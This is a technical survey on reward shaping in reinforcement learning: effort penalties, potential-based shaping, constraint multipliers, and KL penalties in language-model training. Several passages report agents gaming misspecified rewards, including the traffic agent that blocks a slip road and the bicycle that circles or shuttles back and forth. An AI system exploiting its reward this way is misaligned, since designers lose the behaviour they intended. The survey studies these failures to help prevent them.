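Raising w makes the two dips closer in depth relative to the region around them, so a search that samples widely is more likely to settle in the wrong one. A search that improves θ in small steps ends up in whichever dip it starts near. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the false optimum to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground, and remark that too large an effort penalty easily produces this behaviour. That remark comes from experience in the field, and their plot covers only the pendulum.

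Seyde and colleagues found a similar effect in larger problems. They trained agents to swing up a pole on a cart, make a walker walk and make a quadruped run. Each task had three versions: one with frequent rewards, one with sparse rewards, and one with sparse rewards and an action penalty. Without the penalty, all the policy types reached similar final performance on the sparse cart and walker tasks. With it, the ordinary policies learned to save effort instead of looking for the reward, and ended with a return of zero.

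An effort penalty that is small compared with the reward for success can still be large compared with what an agent earns while it is learning. Suppose reaching a goal earns 10, moving around for an episode carries a penalty of 1, and an untrained agent reaches the goal once in 1,000 episodes. Its average return from moving is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so it does better by staying still. An agent that already knew the way would earn 10 − 1 = 9.

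In the same experiment, policies restricted to the extreme commands did solve the sparse tasks with the penalty. Every available action had the same squared size, so the penalty did not favor one over another. After solving the task, however, these policies still used full effort and incurred the full penalty, because no gentler action was available.

One way around the problem is to introduce penalties gradually. Bohlinger and Peters multiply theirs by a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot's performance improves, so the robot can learn to walk before effort is heavily penalized. This helps when walking is still the best policy under the final weights. If it isn't, the gradual increase may only delay the problem. In the standing example, if the penalty weight rises slowly to 0.6, the robot might keep walking at a speed of 0.83, with a reward of −0.18 per step, until it discovers that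 lying down yields 0.

### Robots that stood still for another reason

A robot can learn to stay still even when its effort penalty isn't too large. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, by Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), describes a competition to control a simulated human with a prosthetic leg. In the final round, the reward at each step was 10, minus the squared error in velocity, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared muscle activations. Several entrants found that this reward encouraged their agents to stand still.

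The effort term was too small to explain this. The model had 19 muscles, so the penalty with all of them fully active was 0.019 per step. The penalty for standing still was 1.25², or 1.56, when the requested speed was 1.25 metres per second, as it was at the start of each episode. The second-placed team reported that, out of a possible 10,000 points in an episode, its better policy lost about 7 to effort and about 38 to velocity errors.

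The entrants said the penalty for standing still was too weak. At that requested speed, an agent that stood still earned 8.44 per step, or about 8,400 over a full 1,000-step episode. One that tried to walk and fell after 200 steps could earn at most 2,000, because a fall ended the episode. The 10 points per step removed any reason to fall on purpose, but they also meant that an agent lost a lot of reward if it fell during its first clumsy attempts at walking.

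Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth, multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so standing still at that target speed earned −2. Aditya Bhatt, who came eighth, replaced the reward with 10/(1 + squared error), which lowered the reward for standing from 8.44 to 3.9. Both agents learned to walk, but each competitor also made other changes, so their results do not isolate the effect of changing the reward.

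Ljungström's version also made an early fall better than standing still, because standing for a whole episode would earn −2,000. That version could still work because walking at the right speed earned up to 10 per step.

Another entrant, Lance Rane, found that agents stood still if they always began from the standard starting position, but not if they began from random points in recorded human walking. This suggests that walking was the better policy but the agents had trouble finding it.

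Current rewards can have the same weakness. Xing and colleagues reward their quadruped for matching a commanded velocity. When the robot stands still, this reward term equals exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the commanded speed. If commands are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 metres per second, the range they used, a motionless robot collects an average of 75% of the term's maximum. They found that two of their rewards needed an extra term for moving forward before their main type of algorithm could learn to walk. The high reward for standing still is a likely reason.

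### When penalties produce better movement

Leaving out the penalties can also lead an agent to learn undesirable movements. Xing and colleagues' quadruped learned to vibrate its legs under their two-term reward, which has no penalty on effort or posture. It matched the commanded velocity, but its steps were irregular and unsuitable for a real robot. A simulated two-legged walker, rewarded only for the speed of its torso, learned to drag itself along with its torso about 20 centimetres above the ground.

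The 21-term reward produced a stable gait on the real quadruped, although its feet hit the ground rather hard. This reward added terms for posture, foot timing and smoothness at once, so the comparison does not show how much the smoothness penalties contributed.

Xing and colleagues' solution was to keep the simple reward and fill a quarter of the agent's training data with movements from a conventional controller. The agent learned a regular trot in all five training runs and used less torque than the policy trained on 21 reward terms. But the conventional controller's objective penalises torque, so the designers had moved the effort penalty into the controller rather than removing it.

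Seyde and colleagues tested penalties more directly. In a pendulum swing-up task, a penalty on squared actions led the ordinary policy to use smaller commands, and it received more reward than a policy restricted to extreme commands. For the walker and the quadruped, they tried the same kind of penalty, a penalty on changes between consecutive actions, and both together.

Penalizing the squared action discourages large actions, while penalizing the squared change in action discourages large changes from one step to the next. A motor held at full power has a squared action of 1 at every step and no change between steps. One that flips between −0.1 and 0.1 has a squared action of only 0.01, but a squared change of 0.04. For the second penalty, the researchers had to add the previous action to the state, because otherwise the agent could not tell how much its next action would be penalized.

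The penalties made the movements smaller and smoother. But the policies became only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise, and the quadruped did worse on the original task reward. Smoother movement may still be worth the lower task reward on real hardware, which these experiments did not include.

The best evidence from a working robot comes from Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*. They trained a robot with powered wheels at the ends of its legs to keep down its squared torque, which is directly related to heat loss in the motors, and its mechanical cost of transport, which is the power its joints deliver divided by its weight and speed.

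The robot learned to drive on flat ground and step on uneven ground without a hand-written rule for switching. On missions in Zurich it averaged 1.68 metres per second, about three times as fast as an earlier legged robot, with a 53% lower mechanical cost of transport. The researchers credit the two penalties for the choice between driving and stepping, and the wheels for most of the efficiency gain. The switch resembles the one in the standing example, where the less penalised behaviour changes once a penalty crosses a threshold, but here both driving and stepping get the robot to its destination.

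### What happens when one weight changes

To find out what a penalty does, a researcher has to change only its weight. The recent locomotion papers provide little such evidence about effort penalties. Sabatini and colleagues kept existing reward functions unchanged to compare learning algorithms. They noticed that the G1 humanoid did not always move naturally when it earned high rewards, even though its reward function had 18 terms, but their experiments cannot show which weights were responsible.

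Bohlinger and Peters did vary a single weight, but the penalty applied to a robot's design, not its movements. They trained a neural network to predict how well a robot would walk given its masses, dimensions and motor limits, then searched for designs with high predictions while penalizing squared distance from a reference design. The table shows the average improvement in actual return over ten random starting designs.

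| Penalty weight | Go2 quadruped | MIT Humanoid | Golem hexapod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18.9 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 29.1 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 16.9 |
| 300 | 13.9 | 31.0 | 17.3 |

Removing the penalty gave much worse results than any of the other weights. Without it, the search moved towards designs for which the network's predictions were far too optimistic. For the humanoid, any weight from 5 to 300 gave about the same result, while the hexapod needed a higher weight. The quadruped's peak at 100 may not be a real optimum, because the results at 50 and 150 are both about 14.

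Bohlinger and Peters also tried a search that ignored the predictions and only moved towards the reference design. It achieved 19.6, 28.0 and 16.4 for the three robots, close to the results at a penalty weight of 100. Most of the improvement at that weight could therefore have come from the penalty undoing the random changes to a well-engineered robot, with the main objective contributing little.

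Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive a safe range for the weight on effort in tasks where an agent has to reach a goal with as little effort as possible. They prove that the reward leads to the right policy if the weight is below α/τ and certain other conditions hold. Here α is the reward for reaching the goal, and τ is the highest total effort that a successful policy uses to reach it across all allowed starting points.

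For example, if the goal is worth 10 and the most demanding run takes a total effort of 50, the weight should be below 0.2. At 0.3, the penalty for that run would be 15, and the agent would do better to stay where it was. The researchers estimate τ by first training an agent to reach the goal quickly, without an effort penalty, and measuring how much effort it uses. A fast policy probably uses more effort than necessary, which would make the limit cautious. The theorem assumes a noiseless system and concerns only the best policy, so an agent may still fail to find the goal.

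A penalty weight that works for one agent may fail for a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and a video game, on rewards that differed from what the designers wanted. Some of these rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty on the acceleration of cars. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the noise in the observations.

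More capable agents often earned more of their training reward but did worse by the intended measure, and the decline was sometimes sudden. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop a car on the slip road, which blocked the cars behind it and kept the motorway traffic moving fast. The problem in this case was what the reward measured rather than how it was weighted, but the example shows that tests on a weaker agent can miss a sudden failure in a stronger one.

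## Can guidance and limits be added without distorting the objective?

Designers add shaping terms for two purposes, which a weighted sum does not distinguish. Some terms are guidance, which should help the agent find good behaviour without changing which behaviour is best. Others express a real preference or limit, such as a top joint speed, and should change the best behaviour. For guidance, designers can use potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. For a limit, they can use a constraint and let the training procedure find the weight. Both methods have done well in experiments, but their guarantees depend on conditions that practical systems often fail to meet, and someone still has to choose the limits.

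The Fetch target of Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues includes a penalty on large actions, which is a preference. It also includes a bonus for keeping the gripper near the block, which looks like guidance, since an arm that never touches the block cannot move it around the table.

### Guidance that cancels out

Guidance can distort the objective even on a simple task. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 when it reaches a goal a few steps to its right. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step to the right. A step to the right then earns a net 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each round trip. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle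 for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

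γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. If the states on the bicycle's path have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a step right still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. Going back and forth gains nothing.

The proof takes one line. Over an episode of T steps, the extra rewards add up to

Σₜ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the agent gains each intermediate state's potential on arrival and loses the same amount on departure. Only the first and last states remain. The policy has no influence over the starting state, so if the last term is zero, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out, a nearly optimal policy stays exactly as close to optimal as before.

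Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain that the last term vanishes if episodes run forever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In episodes that end, it can change which policy is best. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, the two-room robot earns 1 for each step in the workshop, and the designer gives the storeroom a potential of 5 and the workshop 0. With no discounting, staying in the workshop earns 10, while crossing to the storeroom just before the last step earns 9 from the task and 5 from shaping, for a total of 14.

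The usual remedy is to treat the end of the episode as a move to a state with zero potential. The robot that crossed late then loses the 5 and finishes with 9. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this remedy also applies when a time limit ends the episode, a case designers can easily overlook.

The remedy also removes some of the guidance. If the only task reward is for reaching a goal, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal get the same total reward, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the final potential, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

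Leaving the best policy unchanged doesn't ensure the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 gridworld the best potential available, the true value of each state. It learned quickly when its initial estimates of future reward were all zero. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Adding a constant to the potential can partly correct for this, because it changes the agent's early exploration without changing which policy is best.

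### Does the guarantee survive state entropy?

Ng and colleagues proved their result for ordinary rewards, and the matching objective also contains state entropy. The argument still works. Take episodes of T steps with no discounting and zero potential at the end. Adding the shaping reward to the matching objective gives

E_ρ[log p*(s)] + H(ρ) − E[Φ(s₀)]/T

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy best matches the target. This holds whatever the other terms are, so any other function of the state distribution could replace the entropy. With discounting, the last term becomes −(1 − γ)E[Φ(s₀)], provided the shaping reward and the state distribution use the same γ. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a corresponding theorem for action entropy.

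To guide the agent without changing its target, the designer has to reward the change in potential between states, not the potential itself. Suppose the two-room robot has a 70/30 target and rarely discovers the storeroom, so the designer adds a plain bonus of 1 there. The bonus multiplies the storeroom's probability by e before the probabilities are rescaled, which changes the target to 46/54. If the designer uses the same number as a potential, the robot gains 1 when it enters the storeroom and loses 1 when it leaves or the episode ends there, and the target stays at 70/30. The Fetch arm's closeness bonus could work the same way, rewarding the arm for approaching the block and penalising it for moving away. This would still encourage the arm to approach the block early in training, but the target would no longer favour being near it.

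An ordinary action or velocity penalty does not have this form. If a robot swings its arm out and returns to the same state, undiscounted potential-based rewards add up to zero, whereas a penalty on squared speed subtracts reward at every step of the movement. Jenner and colleagues prove that when the agent's actions can determine which of the possible next states it reaches, a bounded shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged for every task and every compatible set of dynamics only if its discounted total is the same for all infinite paths from a given start. Such a penalty fails this condition because a robot that keeps moving gets a lower total than one that stays still. It may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task, but there is no general guarantee.

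A designer could make the penalty potential-based by setting Φ(s) = −wv², where v is the joint's speed. The robot would then lose reward for speeding up and regain it for slowing down, so its best policy would be as fast as before. A designer who wants slow joints therefore needs a method other than potential-based shaping.

### Potential-based rewards on a humanoid

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used gridworlds and other small problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid that learned to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. They first tuned a baseline reward for following commands, with penalties on torque and jerky actions. They then added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs, either as direct rewards or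 in potential form.

The potential form sped up learning only marginally, but it made the results more consistent. Over ten training runs, the variance in the final baseline reward was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the baseline alone.

The larger benefit of potential-based terms was that performance changed much less than with direct rewards when the researchers varied each added term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct rewards, high weights made the robot satisfy the added term and neglect the baseline reward. Rewarding an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running robot naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the robot with direct rewards ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the designers had picked by hand, while the robot with potential-based rewards averaged 0.639 metres.

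These results don't quite test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while training with a discount of 0.99. They found training unstable otherwise, probably because discounting in the shaping term can give a small improvement a negative reward. At a potential of 0.9, the potential has to rise by more than 0.009 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive, and this robot takes 100 steps per second.

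The effect of the mismatch is easy to work out, since

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper potential-based shaping. The remainder is a direct reward with a weight of 0.01, so the robot still has a slight incentive to keep its body at 0.6 metres. In the direct version, that term had a weight of 2, 200 times as large. Some of the robustness may therefore come from the weakness of the remaining direct reward, even at ten times the tuned weight.

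The added terms also improved the robot's gait. With the baseline reward alone, it ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both versions of the added terms corrected this. Potential-based terms would not have helped an agent that always found the best policy, but real training stops short of the best policy, and guidance affects which policy it reaches.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

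When a designer wants to change the best behaviour, a constraint states the change directly. The agent maximises the task objective J(π) on the condition that its average effort C(π) stays at or below a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the common way to train such an agent, which combines the two into

J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training. A simple rule is

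λ ← max( 0, λ + η( C(π) − d ) )

where η is a small step size. While effort is above the limit, λ rises and effort becomes more expensive. When effort is below the limit, λ falls, possibly to zero.

At any given moment, the agent maximises an ordinary reward with an effort penalty of weight λ, but the designer sets a limit on average effort and λ adjusts to meet it. Suppose the limit is 5 for the walking robot from the previous section, which earns a reward equal to its speed v and uses an effort of v² + 1 while standing. With λ at 0.1, the robot moves at a speed of 5 and its effort is 26, so λ rises. It stops rising at 0.25, where the speed is 2 and the effort is exactly 5. If the designer later multiplies the task reward by ten, a fixed λ of 0.25 would allow a speed of 20, but an adaptive λ would settle at 2.5 and keep the speed at 2.

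The method works less well with a tighter limit. With a limit of 1.5, the robot could walk steadily at a speed of 0.71. It does better by walking at a speed of 1 for three quarters of the time and lying down for the rest, which takes the same average effort and earns 0.75. But when the multiplier λ is slightly below 0.5, the robot walks all the time and exceeds the limit, and when λ is slightly above 0.5, it lies down all the time. During training, λ tends to keep crossing 0.5, so the robot alternates between these two policies without learning the mixture.

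### Adaptive multipliers against fixed penalties

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed penalties. They minimised effort subject to a minimum task reward, rather than maximising reward subject to a limit on effort. Their multiplier is therefore a weight on the reward, and it grows while the agent falls short of the minimum. As a result, the agent first learns the task and then learns to do it with less effort.

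In three standard simulated tasks, the floor was 0.9 out of a maximum reward of 1 per step. A humanoid that learned to stand under this constraint used 80% less control effort than one trained on the task's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle control, and stood about equally well. On a cart that swings up a pole, the constraint reduced effort by 59%, again with almost the same task reward. When the humanoid had to walk, effort fell by 27%, but task reward also fell, from 0.96 to 0.87. Exceeding the floor brought no benefit, so the agent reduced effort by slowing down.

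A harder test used Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, on rough ground. The robot had to reach a minimum speed while using as little power as possible. For comparison, Bohez and colleagues trained robots with each of four fixed weights on the power penalty and gave no extra reward for exceeding the target speed. Each cell shows how far the robot's speed was above or below the target, in metres per second, and its average power penalty in watts.

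| Target speed | Weight 0.003 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Weight 0.0001 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10, 36 | −0.01, 104 | +0.07, 112 | +0.10, 245 | +0.01, 127 |
| 0.3 | −0.30, 50 | +0.06, 155 | +0.16, 213 | +0.24, 430 | +0.04, 90 |
| 0.5 | −0.50, 61 | +0.13, 251 | +0.13, 333 | +0.26, 808 | +0.05, 143 |

With the largest weight, the robot stood still at every target. The constraint kept it within 0.05 of each target, usually with much less power than the fixed weight that came closest. At the lowest target, however, a weight of 0.001 did about as well with less power. When the researchers used the same two weights but rewarded speed without a cap, the robot stood still at 0.003 and ran to the end of the course at 0.001. The walking example predicts this kind of sudden switch.

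The comparison covers only four fixed weights, each about three times the next, and a finer search might have found a better one. Even so, the designer would have to repeat that search for each target speed. Bohez and colleagues also trained single policies to follow any target speed from 0 to 0.5, and no fixed weight worked well across the whole range. The constrained policy stayed within 0.05 of the target, but at 0.5 it used two and a half times as much power as a policy trained for that speed alone.

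The method also worked on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target while keeping the cube in its gripper visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. For roughly the first 200 training steps, the agent learned only to keep the cube visible. It then learned to reach around obstacles.

Recent work on legged robots uses constraints to shorten the reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a two-legged robot, Bolt, with a reward only for matching the commanded linear and turning velocities. Everything else that the previous section's long rewards penalize, including torque, joint velocity, joint acceleration, posture and gait, becomes a constraint. For example, the velocity constraint measures how far a joint's velocity exceeds its limit. Engineers then set limits, which they can compare with the motors' specifications, instead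 of weights, but they still have many choices to make. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties and adapts their weights during training.

### Keeping the coverage target separate

In distribution matching, a designer can leave the target p* alone and limit joint speed separately:

minimise KL(ρ || p*), subject to average squared joint speed ≤ b

For the D'Claw hand, p* would then be just a uniform distribution over valve angles. In the simple model used earlier, if b corresponds to 0.7 radians per second, the hand can cover every angle without reaching the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and the target is unchanged. A fixed penalty with a weight of 0.5 would still restrict the hand to 95 degrees each way, even if its motors could safely go faster.

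If b corresponds to 0.3 radians per second, the hand can turn the valve only 86 degrees each way. A fixed penalty with a weight of 0.62 would give the same result, so a constraint does not remove the conflict between slow joints and full coverage. But the agent gives up only as much coverage as the limit requires, and the designer can predict the loss by multiplying the speed limit by the length of the episode. The result also doesn't depend on the entropy coefficient. With the coefficient of 250 that Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues report, the multiplier would rise to about 154 and the hand would move at the same speed.

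Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) tested a close relative of this approach in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Their agents spread their time as evenly as possible over pairs of states and actions, subject to a limit on an average cost. Instead of using a multiplier, the method subtracts a fixed weight times the square of any excess over the limit. An agent within the limit loses nothing, so the weight matters much less than in an ordinary penalty. In a gridworld, once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it by several orders of magnitude barely changed the final entropy and mainly slowed training.

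They compared this method with an earlier one that adjusts a multiplier, and the earlier one kept drifting back and forth across the limit. Late in training, they checked how often each method's current policy stayed within the limit or exceeded it by at most 0.01. In the gridworld, the new method's policies passed 92% of these checks and the multiplier method's passed 51%. For a cart that had to swing up a pole without moving too far to either side, the figures were 94% and 53%. The new method's policies also kept the pole up for more than 60 steps about twice as often.

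Theoretical guarantees for multiplier methods often cover only the average over all the policies produced in training, so the single policy a designer deploys can be far over the limit if others are far under it. Wolf and colleagues prove that their final policy comes close to both the best entropy and the limit, but only for finite numbers of states and actions, so the proof does not cover the cart experiment. They did not test limits on joint speed or non-uniform targets over states.

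One experiment required the agent to explore while keeping its state-action distribution within a set KL divergence of a reference policy's. The reference policy always headed for the centre of the area. Raising this limit led the agent to cover the area more evenly. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reverses the roles, maximising a task reward while keeping the entropy above a floor. A designer therefore also has to decide which aim to maximise and which to constrain.

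### Limits that are arbitrary, impossible or too loose

Designers choose limits by hand, just as they choose weights. A limit is usually easier to justify when it comes from a physical fact, such as a motor's rated speed. A preference such as "move gently" has no obvious threshold, and an agent given a speed limit has no reason to go any slower. As training went on, Wolf and colleagues' cart learned to use nearly all the space it was allowed, because this let it swing the pole up faster. If the designer always prefers less effort, the version that Bohez and colleagues used fits that preference more closely, because it minimizes effort while requiring a minimum level of task performance.

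Limits that are sensible individually can also be impossible to satisfy together. In the D'Claw model, for example, the hand cannot both keep its joints within 0.3 radians per second and turn the valve 180 degrees. If a designer imposed both requirements, the multipliers would keep growing and training could become unstable, which is partly why Bohez and colleagues cap theirs. A multiplier that keeps growing suggests a conflict, whereas a fixed weight produces a compromise with no warning. But the multiplier may also keep growing because the agent hasn't yet learned to meet a limit that is possible.

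The most serious safety problem is that standard constraints apply to averages. Suppose a joint's average squared speed is limited to 0.09, equivalent to a steady 0.3 radians per second. A joint that is still 99% of the time and moves at 3 radians per second for the other 1% meets this limit exactly, although it briefly moves ten times as fast as the designer probably intended.

One remedy is to apply the limit in each state. Bohez and colleagues trained a neural network to give every state its own multiplier, and their four-legged robot held its target speed more steadily during training than with a single multiplier. But a limit that can be met on average may be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that starts hanging down cannot earn the reward for being upright while it is still swinging up.

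Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use an intermediate constraint that limits the average over only the worst moments. For the joint that is usually still, the average squared speed over the worst 5% of the time is 1.8, or 20 times the limit, so their method would count this behaviour as a violation. The designer has to choose what fraction of the time counts as the worst, and the method's guarantee requires that some policy can satisfy all the limits by some margin.

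## Does the same problem arise in training language models?

The same problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a model to earn a reward while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. Together, the reward and the penalty define a target distribution over complete responses. How much a shaping term changes that target depends on the strength of the penalty, and at common settings a small difference in reward can take nearly all the probability away from a correct answer.

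### The target behind the penalty

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes this as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only when the response is finished. Each complete response has its own final state, so a target over complete responses is a target over final states. Unlike ρ(s), this target does not account for the time the model spends in earlier states.

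Language models mostly avoid one difficulty from robotics. A robot's dynamics limit which state distributions it can reach, but a language model with the right next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses. A real neural network may still be unable to represent those probabilities exactly.

Let π₀ be the starting model, π the model in training and r(y) the reward for response y. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer, or from a program that checks the answer. The developer maximises

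J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting the logarithms gives

J(π) = −β E_π[ log π(y) − log( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ] = −β KL(π || p*) + β log Z

with

p*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. It doesn't depend on π, so maximising J is the same as matching p*. The target p* is the exponentiated reward used for robots, with the starting model as an extra factor and every weight multiplied by 1/β.

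In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that developers should think of this training as distribution matching. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-reward response, or a few tied ones, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong target from that of approximating the right one badly.

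*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for whole sequences of states, which extends it to agents that use tools. For these agents, the target may again be unreachable. If a search engine's results are partly random, for example, the target can make lucky results more likely than any policy could.

### What a small length penalty does

Suppose a maths question has two correct answers, one long and one short. When the starting model gets the question right, it gives the long answer 80% of the time and the short one 20%. The developer wants slightly shorter answers and subtracts 0.2 from the reward for the long one. Its share of the correct answers in the target is then

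0.8 exp(−0.2/β) / ( 0.8 exp(−0.2/β) + 0.2 )

| β | Long answer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.144 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.0000008% |

The same penalty mildly discourages the penalized behavior at β = 1 and practically forbids it at β = 0.01. At β = 0.1, the penalty would have to be 0.02 to have the same effect as at β = 1.

Raising β weakens the length penalty, but it also weakens the reward for correctness. If the starting model is right 30% of the time and a correct answer earns 1, then, ignoring the length penalty, the target is right only 54% of the time at β = 1 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β to get more correct answers also strengthens every shaping term.

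### Why answers become less varied

Training with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, but less likely to get at least one correct answer in many attempts. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's record of training small models, Verma (2026) reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts fell by about three. Researchers disagree about the cause.

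GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety to the target itself. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the response with the higher reward is more than 10⁴³ times as likely in the target. If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the starting model, whatever β is, so a correct answer that was rare relative to other correct answers stays rare. In both cases, a training algorithm that worked perfectly would still produce little variety.

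Human preferences can have a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, with two possible responses, the target is proportional to π₀(y) p(y)^(1/β), where π₀ is the starting model and p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. If 60% of people prefer the first response and the starting model gives both equally often, the trained model should give the first response 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% at β = 0.1.

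*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives every response some probability if the starting model does. That is true, but the probability can be too small to matter in practice. At β = 0.01, the model would give the long answer in the example about once in 120 million correct answers.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains the problem differently for rewards that are only 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which keeps the 80/20 split. The problem arises when a neural network cannot represent that distribution exactly, so training produces a different one.

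Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy keeps nearly the right proportions among the correct outputs but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output, which should get 36%. Given these numbers, the second policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064, because its small gain in accuracy then outweighs its large loss of variety.

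These two explanations lead to different remedies. The developer needs a better target if the model can fit the current one, but the choice of divergence also matters if it can't, as it did for the robot moving between three places. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) gives the second explanation and attributes the problem to the field's reliance on KL(π || π₀).

But reversing the penalty to KL(π₀ || π) also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it becomes βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They propose changing the rewards instead, with either penalty. Their method, MARA, takes the responses above a quality threshold and picks the one with the highest probability under the starting model. It then adjusts the rewards of the others so that all the responses above the threshold have equal probability in the target.

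*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Rare outcomes then earn more, much like neglected states in the matching algorithm, and training settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards. In the length example, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer before the penalty, the methods give the long answer these shares:

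| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, KL(π \|\| π₀) | 35% | 0.0000008% |
| Reversed penalty, KL(π₀ \|\| π) | 35% | 4% |
| MARA, with both answers above the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Reward divided by probability, no KL penalty | 44% | 44% |

MARA keeps both answers by cancelling the length penalty. That is ideal if the developer wants variety, but not if they want shorter answers.

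*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several penalties on a small task with many correct answers, where the researchers could compute every reward and penalty exactly. Averaged over five runs, their method, CoKL, kept more of the correct answers at similar accuracy. The others either lost accuracy or moved further from the starting model's distribution over correct answers. The exact calculations rule out sampling noise as the cause, but the task is much simpler than training a full-sized model.

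Training does not always make a language model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some datasets. It also cites work showing that the largest drop in variety can come before reinforcement learning, when developers train the model on example responses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty helps preserve variety when the starting model is capable, but can hold back learning when that model is weak.

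### Matching a reward-shaped distribution on purpose

Some methods explicitly aim to match a distribution. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to match π₀(y) exp(βr(y)), using a small extra network to estimate the normalising constant. Here β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so *FlowRL*'s β of 15 corresponds to about 0.067 in the earlier notation, before other adjustments.

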